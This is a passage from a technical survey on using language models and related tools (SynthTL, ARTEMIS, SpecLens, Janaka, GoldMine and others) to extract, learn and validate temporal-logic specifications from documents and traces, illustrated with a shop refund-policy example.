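The translators in the previous section received requirements that somebody had already picked out. A whole document also contains explanations, examples and advice, and one rule may draw on several pages. Suppose the shop's returns policy states on page 3 that the agent must verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund, and on page 12 that large refunds also need approval. Only an appendix defines "large" as above 500 euros and states that a manager must give the approval. To draft the second rule, a language model must recognise the sentence on page 12 as a rule and combine it with the appendix. If no page says whether an approval expires, the model should report the gap, because any formula it writes will treat approvals as either expiring or not expiring.

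The experiments below all concern temporal formulas, except those on DAINFER+, which infers rules about a program's memory, and SpecLens, which looks for rules that a document omits or states ambiguously.

### Finding the rules in a manual

In *Extracting Formal Specifications from Documents Using LLMs for Automated Testing*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave language models whole documents and asked for temporal formulas in a single step. The 37 documents averaged 2,966 words and came from the open-source systems ArduPilot and PX4, which fly drones, and Autoware, which drives cars. Two experts independently wrote formulas for each document, exchanged their results and kept the 603 they agreed on. Each model processed every document three times, and experts compared the pooled output with the 603 formulas.

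The single-step method found about half of the rules. It did worse on documents with many rules. For example, the page on ArduPilot's return-to-launch mode contains 44 rules, and no model found more than 15.

Some errors were simplifications. The models tended to write simple limits, such as G(moving_distance ≤ MAX_DIST), rather than rules about how a vehicle should react to events. They also split the sentence "It will climb or descend at up to 2.5m/s" into separate formulas for climbing and descending. Both formulas are correct, but Li and colleagues argue that such fragments use up a model's limited output and leave less room for harder rules.

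Other errors were fabrications. The ArduPilot text says that a setting called FOLL_BEHAVE controls whether a following drone points in the same direction as the lead vehicle or towards it. The text gives no numerical values, but a model wrote one formula for the value 0 and one for the value 1. In the real software, 1 does make the drone face the lead vehicle, as in the second formula, but the value for matching the lead vehicle's direction is 2. One of the invented rules was thus correct by luck, and a test on the running software would not have shown that the model had made it up.

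Li and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first marks the sentences that state rules, returning only the sentence numbers to keep its output short, and then translates each marked sentence. The table gives rule recall, which Li and colleagues call accuracy, and the share of the output that was wrong.

| Model | Recall, one step | Wrong, one step | Recall, two steps | Wrong, two steps |
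|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7% | 16.6% | 71.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 22.6% | 51.4% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 45.4% | 24.3% | 63.3% | 22.4% |

On the return-to-launch page, Llama now found 39 of the 44 rules. Part of the gain may come from better instructions, because the marking prompt also describes four kinds of sentence that count as rules, and the single-step prompt does not. The share of wrong output hardly changed. That share may be an overestimate, since any formula whose sentence was missing from the experts' list counted as wrong, even if the experts had overlooked a valid rule.

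The two-step method also shows a reviewer each formula next to its source sentence, which makes mistranslated or invented formulas easier to spot. The reviewer can find rules in the sentences the model left unmarked only by reading those sentences too.

In *DAINFER+*, Masoudian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take on the narrower task of inferring aliasing rules from the documentation of Java libraries. An aliasing rule says that two expressions can refer to the same object. For example, HashMap.get can return the object that HashMap.put stored under the same key. When they gave ChatGPT the documentation of one Android class, all nine aliasing rules it produced were wrong.

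DAINFER+ splits the task into smaller questions. It uses the declared types to exclude pairs that cannot match, and it compares the nouns in method names, so that getIdentifier goes with setIdentifier. It also classifies each method's description by memory operation, such as reading or inserting. An optimisation step then looks for as many aliasing pairs as these constraints allow. In its best reported setting, DAINFER+ classified descriptions with a sentence-embedding model, which converts sentences into vectors, by matching each description to the most similar operation. This setting reached 79% rule precision and 88% rule recall. With a prompted generative language model instead, precision was 80% and recall 82%.

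We can infer little about temporal rules from these figures. Java documentation declares the type of every value, and a method can perform only a few memory operations, whereas a returns policy declares no types and its rules can require almost anything.

### SynthTL and the Arm bus protocol

The complete formula for a text can be too long for anyone to check, even when every sentence in the text matters. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, built SynthTL to address this problem and used it on Arm's AMBA AHB protocol, which governs how the parts of a chip share a bus. They translated descriptions of the controller, worker and arbiter modules. The descriptions have 268 to 643 words, and the corresponding formulas have 351 to 490 operators and variables.

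SynthTL splits the text into a tree. For example, one rule in the protocol requires, roughly, that if a read is in progress and the signal HREADY is high, the output must match the bus data at the next step. The language model replaces the phrase "read transaction is in progress and HREADY is high" with a symbol A and translates the rest of the sentence into a formula containing A. It then splits A into C ("HREADY is high") and D ("read transaction is in progress") and translates A as C ∧ D. This continues until nothing is left to split. A program substitutes the pieces back into one another, so the model never has to write the complete formula.

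The formula for D is ¬HWRITE ∧ (HTRANS_SEQ ∨ HTRANS_NONSEQ), but the phrase contains none of these signal names, so translating it requires information from elsewhere in the text. SynthTL retrieves related passages from the description and adds them to the prompt, along with a list of all the design's variables.

For each piece of text, the model proposes several ways to split it and several translations. A person accepts or rejects each proposal and supplies a correct version if none is acceptable. The number of complete formulas is the product of the number of options for each piece. For the controller, GPT-3.5's proposals combined into about 7 × 10^16 formulas. The person doesn't have to inspect the combinations, so their work grows only with the sum of the options.

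If the person accepts several readings of a piece, a model checker searches for a combination that the chip design satisfies. It first tries the least restrictive way of completing a partial tree. If the design violates that completion, it violates every other one too, so SynthTL discards them all. In the experiments, this removed 50% to 94% of the candidates. Among the formulas that the design satisfies, SynthTL returns the most restrictive. If the design satisfies none, SynthTL flags the pieces that may be responsible. When Mendoza and colleagues inserted a wrong operator into a correct tree, the more selective version of this procedure flagged 38.5% of the pieces on average and included the faulty one in 97% of cases.

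If the design contains a bug, the search can discard the reading of a sentence that would expose it. When a person accepts two readings and the bug makes the design violate only one, the search drops that one and keeps the other. The experiments on the search did not test this case because they used a correct handwritten formula from earlier research in place of the design.

SynthTL produced a correct formula for all three modules, with considerable human help. These are the figures for GPT-4:

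| | Controller | Worker | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces in the final tree | 58 | 47 | 61 |
| Inspections by a person | 92 | 81 | 117 |
| Formulas a person had to supply | 17 | 16 | 25 |
| Splits a person had to supply | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A person therefore supplied the formula for about a third of the pieces. These formulas averaged about 3% of the length of the complete formula, but together they had 55% to 63% as many symbols as it did. GPT-3.5 needed almost the same number of corrections. Newer models would probably need fewer, but Mendoza and colleagues tested only these two.

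The comparison tool, nl2spec, also translates piece by piece. It was given correct pieces from the start but failed in all six runs to assemble a correct formula, because it relies on a language model to combine the pieces. Both tools needed a similar number of corrections, but SynthTL saved effort because the formulas a person had to read or write were several times shorter.

The study covers only part of the work of formalising a manual. The three descriptions came from the earlier research, whose authors had already extracted them from Arm's documentation and worded them for formalisation. That research also supplied a correct formula to check the result against, which a team working on a new protocol would not have.

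### ARTEMIS lets people judge traces

SynthTL's users must be able to read at least short temporal formulas. Many people who know what a system should do can't read them, but they can judge whether a particular run is acceptable. ARTEMIS, which Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) present in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, relies on that judgment. It works on single requirements, so it could be used after a step that extracts requirements from a document.

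One of their examples requires an autopilot to "latch" a pull-up if the aircraft exceeds its sensor limits, the pilot is not in control and the system has not failed. The word "latch" does not specify when the pull-up starts or how long it lasts.

Like NeuroNL2LTL, ARTEMIS first has a language model write the requirement in structured English, which a conventional program then converts into LTL. In FRETish, the version of structured English used for most of the tests, a sentence consists of fields such as a scope ("while …"), a condition ("upon …" or "whenever …"), a timing ("immediately", "eventually") and a response. The model generates several candidates for each fragment of the requirement, including nine for the pull-up fragment. "Upon limit" starts the obligation when the limit signal first becomes true, while "whenever limit" starts it every time the signal is true.

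The user then compares the fragments with the original requirement to confirm that nothing is missing or added. In one example, the user rejects a split that omits the condition about the pilot and the failures.

Next, ARTEMIS gives each candidate a small formula that uses only the propositions in its fragment. For "immediately pullup" this is *pullup*, and for "at next point pullup" it is X *pullup*. The user can then judge a trace that shows only whether the aircraft pulls up at each step. ARTEMIS checks that, for some behaviour of the other propositions, the small formula agrees with every full formula it stands for. The user's verdict on a fragment can therefore also eliminate full formulas.

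Finally, ARTEMIS chooses traces that eliminate as many candidates as possible. Suppose *a* of the remaining candidates allow a trace *t* and *d* forbid it. Accepting *t* eliminates the *d* candidates that forbid it, and rejecting *t* eliminates the *a* that allow it, so ARTEMIS looks for the trace with the largest min(*a*, *d*). When each trace removes about half of the candidates, *n* candidates require about log₂ *n* traces. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, chooses traces that separate two candidates at a time and may need *n* − 1. For the nine pull-up candidates, LTLTalk may need up to eight traces, while ARTEMIS needs three in the paper's example.

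The shop could use the same method to choose among the weak-until, until and eventually drafts. The manager rejects ⟨greet, refund, verify⟩, which eliminates the eventually draft, and accepts ⟨greet, answer, close⟩, which eliminates the until draft. These two answers leave only the weak-until draft, and the manager doesn't have to read any formulas.

The method works only if the right formula is among the candidates. If the model had offered only the until and eventually drafts, which are both wrong, a single verdict would have eliminated one, and ARTEMIS would have stopped because only one candidate remained. The manager would have had no sign that the right formula was missing.

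### ARTEMIS's accuracy and the effort it saves

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from five collections, including a medical ventilator, robots for nuclear sites and Lockheed Martin aircraft controls. Experts had written formulas for all of them. For three of the collections, experts also listed other plausible readings, up to 64 for one requirement. Each system produced ten candidates per requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to a plausible formula. This measure is lenient because the user must still find the right candidate among the ten.

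Across all five collections, ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best competing method with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. Its advantage was largest on requirements with longer formulas. On the longer robotics requirements, it succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4.1, while no competing method succeeded. On a small collection from driving, robotics and electronics, ARTEMIS and the best competing method did equally well with GPT-4.1.

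SynthTL, one of the competing methods, splits a sentence along the structure of a temporal formula. This is impossible for 101 of the requirements because a phrase like "upon limit" affects several parts of the formula at once. On these requirements, SynthTL scored zero, while ARTEMIS scored 61% with Gemini and 27% with GPT-4.1.

The choice of requirements probably favoured ARTEMIS. Each requirement had a plausible formula that structured English can express, and for each collection ARTEMIS used the same structured English that experts had used to write the reference formulas. Mendoza and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fixed set of patterns covered more than 90% of real requirements, so testing only requirements that structured English can express may matter little in practice.

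The evaluation of ARTEMIS measured validation effort by generating up to 1,000 candidates for each requirement and simulating a user who accepted or rejected traces according to an expert's formula. The most demanding requirement took 93 traces with LTLTalk, while no requirement took more than 11 with ARTEMIS. The average reduction was smaller, a factor of 1.74 over all requirements and 2.52 over those with more than ten candidates. The traces were easy to read, with about three steps and three propositions on average.

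The simulation was easier than real use in two respects. First, it added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so a correct one was always available. Without them, Gemini failed to find a correct formula within 1,000 attempts for 14% of the requirements. Second, the simulated user never made a mistake, while a real user who misjudges one trace can permanently eliminate the right formula.

### SpecLens looks for what a document leaves open

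Both tools are designed for text that contains a rule to translate. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) study passages where the rule is missing. They focus mainly on the standards for 5G mobile networks, which define message formats precisely but explain in ordinary English how equipment should respond. A valid message can arrive in a situation that the English does not cover.

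SpecLens treats such a document as an incomplete description of a state machine. Let Δ(*s*, *m*) be the set of next states that the text allows when equipment in state *s* receives message *m*. If the set has exactly one member, the text determines the next state. An empty set is a gap, and a set with two or more members is a fork. The returns policy has a gap if it doesn't cover a second refund request that arrives while the first awaits approval. It has a fork if "verify before a refund" could mean once per session or once per refund.

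Gaps in a standard can lead implementations to behave differently. In 5G, a network can order a base station to release some of a phone's data sessions, but the standard has no rule for when a listed session is no longer active. One open-source implementation, OpenAirInterface, ignores the outdated entry and releases the others. Another, srsRAN, rejects the order and disconnects the phone completely.

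SpecLens examines one procedure at a time. A program first collects every section about the procedure and inserts the text of the clauses they refer to, so that the language model has all the relevant passages together. The model then answers two sets of questions. The first set covers whether the text makes clear when each step applies and what it does. The second covers order, such as which of two overlapping requests comes first and whether a pending obligation must eventually end. SpecLens skips the second set when a procedure has no overlapping requests or loops. For each finding, the model describes the behaviours that the text permits, and a conventional program checks whether another device could detect the difference between them.

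Dang and colleagues compared this process with plain prompting, in which they gave the same models the same collected text and asked them directly to list what it leaves open. They tested both methods on 36 procedures with three small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash).

| | SpecLens | Plain prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 525 | 551 |
| Different sections covered | 336 | 287 |
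| Different messages covered | 127 | 103 |
| Findings that repeat a missing rule already reported at the same place | 155 | 269 |
| Findings that involve several protocol steps | 58% | 42% |

With plain prompting, the models repeatedly reported the same kind of problem, an optional field where the text does not define what happens if it is missing. They found fewer cases where the order of several steps is unclear, which matter most for temporal rules. Larger models did not help with these cases. With plain prompting, the share of findings that involved several steps stayed near 30% from the smallest GPT-5.4 model to the largest, but with SpecLens even the smallest reached 50% to 60%.

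These figures measure only coverage. To check correctness, Dang and colleagues examined the 197 proposals from GPT-5.4 mini. They confirmed 40 by reading the code of the two implementations, and two experts both accepted 145 of the remaining 157. In tests that drew on all three models' findings, the two implementations behaved differently in 60 cases.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 entire standards and let them choose their own methods and tools. The models produced 530 findings, of which 244 (46%) were genuine. Another 185 were points that the standards deliberately leave open, which the models reported as oversights. In one case, a model reported a priority rule as unclear even though the clause it quoted leaves the matter to the network operator.

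Claude Opus 5 also had weak recall, fully recovering 14 of 36 SpecLens findings in a comparison on four procedures. For the other 22, it at best named the right feature without identifying the step at fault. The paper gives no such figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is one-sided because it does not count genuine findings that the large models made and SpecLens missed.

SpecLens's own recall is unknown because no complete list of gaps exists, but indirect evidence suggests it is far from perfect. SpecLens repeats its search until two consecutive rounds consist mostly of duplicates, which took three to five rounds per procedure on average. All three small models met this stopping rule, yet only 5% to 17% of the findings appeared on all three lists, depending on how strictly the researchers matched them. This suggests that a model can stop producing new findings long before it has found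 every gap.

### Omitted rules

A missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one. Removing a rule from a set cannot create a contradiction, and any system that obeys the full set also obeys what remains. An incomplete set therefore passes any parser, consistency check or model checker that the complete set passes. Traces like those in ARTEMIS do not reveal missing rules either, because they distinguish between versions of a requirement that somebody has already supplied. If the shop's draft contains only the identity rule, the manager can answer every question about it correctly, and the monitor will still let the agent pay a verified customer 5,000 euros without approval.

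Somebody has to start from the document to find the omission. ARTEMIS allows this on a small scale, because the user compares the fragments with the full requirement and can see that a condition is missing. For a whole manual, a reviewer could list every sentence and record either the rule that covers it or the reason it needs none. This takes time, but it lets people check the sentences that a two-step extraction left unmarked.

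A second, independent extraction gives a rough estimate of how many rules are still missing. Suppose two readers each find 30 valid rules, with 20 in common. The second reader has then found two thirds of the first reader's rules. If the readers work independently and all rules are equally easy to find, the second reader has also found about two thirds of all the rules, which puts the total near 45. Together the readers have found 40, so about five are still missing. If the readers are language models, more are probably missing, because both models are likely to overlook the same difficult passages.

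Some omissions occur because the document does not contain the rule. Of the 530 findings from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 30 concerned matters that the standard leaves to another document, so anyone extracting rules from that standard alone would miss them. A shop may also have rules that no one has written down because every employee takes them for granted, and an agent that has replaced those employees has no manual to learn them from.

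## Learning a formula from an explanation and example traces: Janaka

The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes two main ways to obtain a temporal formula. Either a person states the requirement, in logic or in a form that is easier to use, or a program learns it from examples of good and perhaps bad behaviour. Some systems combine the two, because a sentence has several readings and many formulas fit a set of traces, but far fewer formulas match both.

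For example, the shop's good sessions ⟨greet, answer, close⟩ and ⟨greet, verify, refund⟩ are enough to pick the weak-until draft from the three refund drafts, but they fit the greeting rule equally well, so the written requirement is needed to choose between the two. GR1MINE, the trace-only learner in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026), handles such ties by trying increasingly complex formulas and returning the first one that separates good traces from bad, even if the user meant a different one.

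The experiments below concern temporal formulas, except where the text mentions program contracts, TLA+ models or automata.

### How Janaka combines a language model with a solver

*Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called Janaka. Its inputs are traces of correct behaviour and an explanation in English. In the paper's main example, an app's designer explains that a user who logs in remains logged in until they log out or their session expires. The log records four propositions: *p* (the user logs in), *q* (the user continues to use the app), *r* (the session expires) and *s* (the user logs out).

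Janaka then works in four steps:

1. A language model receives the traces, the explanation, the definitions of LTL and some worked examples, and proposes five formulas.
2. Janaka scores each formula on the traces. If the best one reaches a threshold, Janaka returns it and stops.
3. Otherwise, it turns the best formulas into templates. It draws each formula as a tree of operators and propositions, blanks out some nodes at random and leaves room for small new branches.
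4. Gurobi, a program for mathematical optimisation, fills in the blanks so as to maximise the total score on the traces.

For the app, the model proposed F(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))). The leading F makes this formula almost worthless, because a single moment when nobody logs in satisfies it. But q U (r ∨ s) is correct, and Janaka kept it in the formula it returned, G(p → G(q U (r ∨ s))). The intended formula was G(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))). Janaka's version is too strict because it also forbids a user from doing nothing after logging out.

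The scoring rule may explain the extra G. In what Gupta and colleagues call the robust semantics, the score of G φ is a sum over all remaining steps of the trace, so nesting one G inside another can raise the score without improving the rule. For the app, the repair raised the total from 0.60 to 8.79. In another case, a repair that mainly added an inner G raised the total from 8.99 to 36.11.

The alternative, the discounted semantics, keeps scores between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. If a trace first violates G *p* at step *i*, the score is 1 − α^i, where the user sets the discount factor α. With α = 0.9, the rule "never issue a refund" scores 0.88 on a session with a refund at step 20, even though the session violates the rule. A score of 1 is equivalent to the trace satisfying the formula only when there is no discounting.

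Janaka therefore guarantees only that an accepted formula is well-formed and that its average score on the traces reaches the threshold. With discounting, the formula may still reject some traces. Janaka does not compare the final formula with the explanation, which influences the result only through the model's proposals.

### The 17 case studies

Gupta and colleagues started from 17 known formulas. For each, they generated traces by walking at random through an automaton for the formula and wrote a description by hand. The traces therefore agreed with the description, while a real log and manual often disagree.

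They judged that 16 of the 17 final formulas expressed the intent of the original. In the remaining case, the language model, ChatGPT 4.0, produced nothing useful. The solver's repairs improved the formula in 12 cases. In the examples shown in the paper, a repair took between 5 seconds and 48 minutes.

Adding traces to the explanation improved the model's formula in 10 cases and left it equally good in three. Given only traces, the model struggled to produce anything useful, though Gupta and colleagues report no scores for this test. When they gave the solver the traces and an empty template, it also found no useful formula before the time limit. Starting from the model's rough guess made the search small enough to finish.

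These comparisons are noisy. Given both the explanation and the traces, the model's printed answers for the app scored 0.75, 1.00 and 3.00 in different runs, on a scale that was supposed to go from 1 to 5. Its answer from the explanation alone scored 1.75. Feeding the model the traces in small batches gave worse results, because it kept making small changes to its formula.

The grades are also unreliable. The paper prints ten repaired formulas, two for each of five cases, and none is semantically equivalent to the original, yet one received full marks. In that case, the original rule requires that after someone opens a window or door, a security system checks for motion until it identifies an intruder and then eventually sounds an alarm. The repaired rule is G((a ∨ b) → F(G c → (d ∧ F e))), where *a* and *b* are the openings, *c* is the motion check, *d* is the identification of an intruder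 and *e* is the alarm. A system that never checks for motion satisfies the repaired rule, because G c is then false, which makes the inner implication true.

A higher score did not always mean a better formula. Under the discounted semantics, one repair raised the score but replaced a formula that fit every trace with one that did not, and the grade fell from 3.75 to 3.00. Under the robust semantics, the repair for the security system made the formula fit every trace, but only by loosening it, and the grade fell from 3.75 to 2.50.

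Janaka's prompt instructs the model to include every proposition that appears in the traces. Before using Janaka, the shop would therefore have to delete greetings and answers from the log, or the model would have to mention them in the refund rule.

### Later systems that check drafts against recorded runs

The results with ChatGPT 4.0 are now mainly of historical interest, but testing a model's draft on recorded behaviour has become more common. Newer systems often return the failures to the model instead of passing the draft to a solver. In *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026), a language model drafts contracts for Java programs from tests and observations of those tests running. A bounded model checker, which examines the program's behaviour up to a fixed limit, compares the contract with the code and the observations. If it finds a counterexample, the model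 receives it and tries again.

*Specula* (2026) applies a similar loop to TLA+ models of distributed and concurrent systems. Its agents add logging to the code, collect traces and test whether the TLA+ model permits them. Because a model that permitted everything would pass this test, *Specula* also uses a model checker to reject drafts that allow invalid states. Janaka has no second test. It uses only good traces, and extra constraints in the solver remove the most obvious trivial formulas, such as p ∨ ¬p.

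According to *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), most benchmarks still grade specifications against reference answers, by proof success or by human judgement, and few use traces from a running system.

### Networks that turn a trace directly into a formula

A neural network can also learn to write formulas from traces without any English. İsık, Aydin Gol and Cinbis (2024), in *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic*, trained three kinds of small network to do this: a transformer of the type first used for translation, one modelled on Llama, and Mamba, a newer design that updates an internal state as it processes a sequence. Each network's only input is one trace.

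The training data came from an earlier project that generated random formulas and found a satisfying trace for each. The traces are infinite, with a beginning followed by a section that repeats forever, and a step may leave the values of some propositions unspecified. The network writes the formula one symbol at a time, and a simple rule makes it stop exactly when the formula is complete.

These are the averages over three training runs, on 99,038 test traces:

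| Network | Parameters | Trace satisfies the formula | Identical to the original formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.8 million | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Mamba | 0.7 million | 98.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama-style | 0.25 million | 95.8% | 0.9% |

The third column, which İsık and colleagues call correctness, is a weak test, because the formula "true" would score 100%. The last column is too strict, because it compares formulas as strings.

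To detect trivial answers, İsık and colleagues introduced a measure called distinctiveness. It is 1 minus the share of other traces in a batch that also satisfy the formula, so "true" scores 0 and a formula that fits only its own trace scores 1. On 1,000 test traces, the formulas from one of the Mamba networks averaged 0.95, compared with 0.94 for the original formulas.

High distinctiveness is desirable in a summary of one trace but not in a rule for a whole system. Suppose 990 of the shop's 1,000 sessions are safe, and the shop gives the network one of them. The correct refund rule also accepts the other 989, so its distinctiveness is 1 − 989/999, or about 0.01. A formula that just lists the session's events in order would score close to 1. The networks tend to describe their input. For example, given a trace in which *b* always holds and *d* is false at the start, all nine trained networks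 wrote "not *d* now, and always *b*".

The networks' advantage is speed. Mamba produced a formula 8,327 times faster than a program that tests every formula with up to four operators. When that program also had to choose the most distinctive formula, Mamba was 264,019 times faster. But the exhaustive program returns all the short formulas that fit, and the best of them are highly distinctive. Mamba returns a single formula, which has about 18 operators on average, and some of the networks' outputs repeat "next" 25 or 30 times in a row.

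### Asking about traces on which two formulas disagree

Janaka and the networks have no traces beyond those they are given, whereas an active learner can request the verdicts it needs. In a 2020 system by Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, the user supplied a description and one example trace, then judged further behaviours that distinguished the candidate formulas. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, point out that the right formula might be missing from that system's candidates. ARTEMIS, whose candidates come from a language model, has the same weakness.

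Roy and Huang's learner instead lists every LTLf formula up to a chosen size, apart from some redundant forms, and keeps those that agree with all the traces labelled so far. It takes the smallest as its hypothesis and compares it with another of the remaining formulas. If it finds a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, the teacher, a person who knows the intended behaviour, labels that trace as acceptable or not. The learner then discards every formula that disagrees with the label, including one of the two it compared. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner discards the second without consulting the teacher.

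To find a distinguishing trace, the learner first scans a pool of short traces. If none of them separates the two formulas, it searches longer traces event by event, replacing each formula after every event with whatever the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For the weak-until and eventually drafts of the refund rule, the search can start with *refund*. The weak-until draft then becomes "false", because no later event can satisfy it, while the eventually draft still requires a verification. Both would reject the session if it ended here, so the search continues. After *verify*, the eventually draft accepts and the weak-until draft still rejects, so ⟨refund, verify⟩ is a distinguishing trace. ⟨verify, refund⟩ is an equally short one, and the order of the search determines which of the two the teacher sees.

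The shortest trace that distinguishes the weak-until draft from the until draft is the empty one, which contains neither a refund nor a verification. A shop manager might be puzzled by a question about an empty session. Restricting the learner to sessions with at least one event allows a question about ⟨greet⟩ instead.

The manager accepts ⟨greet⟩ and rejects ⟨refund, verify⟩. As with ARTEMIS, these two verdicts leave only the weak-until draft. One question would not have been enough, because no single session separates the weak-until draft from both the until draft and the eventually draft. If the weak-until draft accepts a session that the until draft rejects, that session contains neither a refund nor a verification, so the eventually draft accepts it too. If the weak-until draft rejects a session, the until draft also rejects it.

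### How many questions the learner needed

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, using a simulated teacher that always answered correctly. For 20 of them, the learner could ask about any sequence of events. The other 16 concerned simple simulated worlds, such as a taxi and an office robot, and the learner could ask only about sequences possible in those worlds. The learner ran five times per target.

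| | Any sequence | Simulated worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the learner compares all rivals | 100 of 100 runs | 80 of 80 runs |
| Correct when it compares three rivals at a time | 92 of 100 runs | 40 of 80 runs |
| Average labels when it compares all rivals | 16.2 | 12.5 |

The labels include those for ten random traces at the start, so Roy and Huang count an average of 6.2 and 2.5 further questions. The second figure is probably too low, because some runs in the simulated worlds used only five labels in total, which suggests that the initial ten traces contained repeats.

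In Roy and Huang's notation, the refund rule has size six. Targets of that size needed 18.6 labels on average when any sequence was allowed, and the computation took about a second. The search grows quickly for larger formulas. With a size limit of nine, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 GB of memory. The experimenters also gave the learner an advantage that a shop would lack by setting its size limit just one above the target's size.

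Random testing was not a reliable substitute for comparing all the rival formulas. When the learner compared only three at a time, 60 random tests exposed all 44 wrong results for unrestricted sequences. In the simulated worlds, however, even 300 tests exposed only 21 of 135, because random behaviour rarely reached a situation where the wrong formula mattered.

Restricting the questions to possible traces can hide part of a rule. In the taxi world, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them" are indistinguishable, because no taxi can deliver a passenger it has not picked up. If the shop's refund tool blocks refunds to unverified customers, every possible session satisfies the refund rule, and the learner cannot distinguish the rule from "true". If a programmer later removes that check, a specification without the rule will not catch refunds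 to unverified customers.

The teacher can give hints in English, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". Roy and Huang suggest that a language model could translate these hints into formulas, but they used no language model in these experiments and assumed the translations were correct. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by at most 16%.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a larger role in *L\*LM*, which learns an automaton from demonstrations and a task description. The model itself answers the questions about which behaviours are acceptable, so a person doesn't have to label them. They report that the description greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. However, if the model misreads the description, its answers will reflect the misreading.

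### Wrong answers, hints and traces

Roy and Huang leave mistaken labels to future work, and their method, like ARTEMIS, has no way to recover from one. If the manager approves ⟨refund, verify⟩ by mistake, the method discards the weak-until and until drafts, leaving only the eventually draft of the three. If a teacher has an independent 2% chance of mislabeling each trace, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 labels is 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%. Asking again about a few decisive traces would be an easy precaution.

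Wrong hints did not harm the exhaustive method when they only changed the order in which it compared rival formulas. But when they restricted the search, they reduced its success rate to between 54% and 74%, depending on the kind of hint and the setting. Some of these failures were minor, such as learning a formula that differed from the target only on the empty trace.

A wrong hint can also prevent the query that would reveal the error. Suppose the manager says that a verification must always happen, and a translator turns this into F verify. The learner then considers only formulas that reject sessions without a verification. These formulas all agree on such sessions, so the learner never generates a query about one. Unless the initial sample contains an acceptable session without a verification, the learner will return the until draft.

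Janaka has a different problem if its examples of correct behaviour include a bad session. None of the three refund drafts accepts both ⟨greet, verify, refund⟩ and ⟨greet, refund, verify⟩. A solver that must satisfy every trace would have to loosen the rule, for instance to F refund → F verify, which allows the agent to refund first and verify later. The discounted score can tolerate one bad session among many because Janaka averages over the traces. Like the pruning step in automaton mining, however, it can also lead to a rare legitimate exception being rejected.

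## Language models compared with classical miners: GoldMine, Daikon and Houdini

Published comparisons between language models and classical miners mostly favour the models. But the tools usually receive different evidence and can express different kinds of rule, and the result depends heavily on the scoring. Two studies used the same 120 programs, and a language-model tool beat a miner in the first but lost to it in the second.

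The hardware experiments below concern temporal formulas. Those on Java programs concern contracts, which constrain a single call and not the order of events.

### GoldMine and Spec2Assertion

Chip designers often write temporal rules as SystemVerilog assertions, in which each step is a clock cycle and a condition leads to a consequence. *Spec2Assertion* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chip that must raise a timeout flag three cycles after a request gets no acknowledgement, and a retry signal one cycle after that. In LTL, this rule is G((request ∧ ¬acknowledge) → X X X (timeout ∧ X retry)).

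GoldMine, a miner from 2010, needs the source code of a finished design. It simulates the design to obtain traces and searches them for patterns, guided by an analysis of how the signals depend on one another. *AssertionBench* (Pulavarthi, Nandal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an assertion for an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two units may use a shared resource: whenever the arbiter is in state 1 and the second unit makes a request, the first unit gets no grant. A miner can find such a rule only if the simulation reaches that situation.

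Spec2Assertion never sees the design. It gives the chip's specification document to GPT-4o and works in four phases:

1. GPT-4o reads the document a few sentences at a time and extracts descriptions of how signals behave. The prompt contains the list of signals, some sentence patterns and the most recent descriptions.
2. The tool removes duplicates and replaces phrases with signal names, so that "when data should be written to the bus" becomes *bus_wen*. It also drops sentences that don't describe one event causing another.
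3. GPT-4o turns each remaining sentence into formal statements. A sentence that grants access in order of arrival, but by priority in a tie, becomes two statements.
4. The tool discards statements that contain no known signal. GPT-4o splits each of the others into a condition and a consequence, and an ordinary program assembles the assertion.

Wu and colleagues compared GoldMine with Spec2Assertion and with AssertLLM, an earlier tool that also prompts a language model with the document. They used four designs of 400 to 1,200 lines and tried to prove the assertions on the finished designs with JasperGold, a commercial verification tool. These are the totals:

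| | GoldMine | AssertLLM | Spec2Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 1,007 | 388 | 479 |
| Non-trivial assertions | 96 | 320 | 479 |
| Assertions with correct syntax | 96 | 218 | 446 |
| Assertions that JasperGold proved | 20 | 64 | 118 |

Most of GoldMine's assertions came from one design of about 420 lines. It produced 906 for that design, only 37 of them non-trivial. GoldMine examines each bit of a signal separately, so an 8-bit bus yields eight assertions, and with several buses it tries every combination. It produced no assertions for another design, a serial interface called UART, because it failed to extract clean traces from the simulation.

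The tools differed much more in how many assertions they produced than in the share that was correct. JasperGold proved 21% of GoldMine's non-trivial assertions and 25% of Spec2Assertion's. GoldMine had the higher share on a third design, the I2C bus controller, where JasperGold proved 11 of its 18 assertions and 33 of Spec2Assertion's 111. A failed proof does not always mean that an assertion is wrong, because JasperGold may check inputs that never occur in practice.

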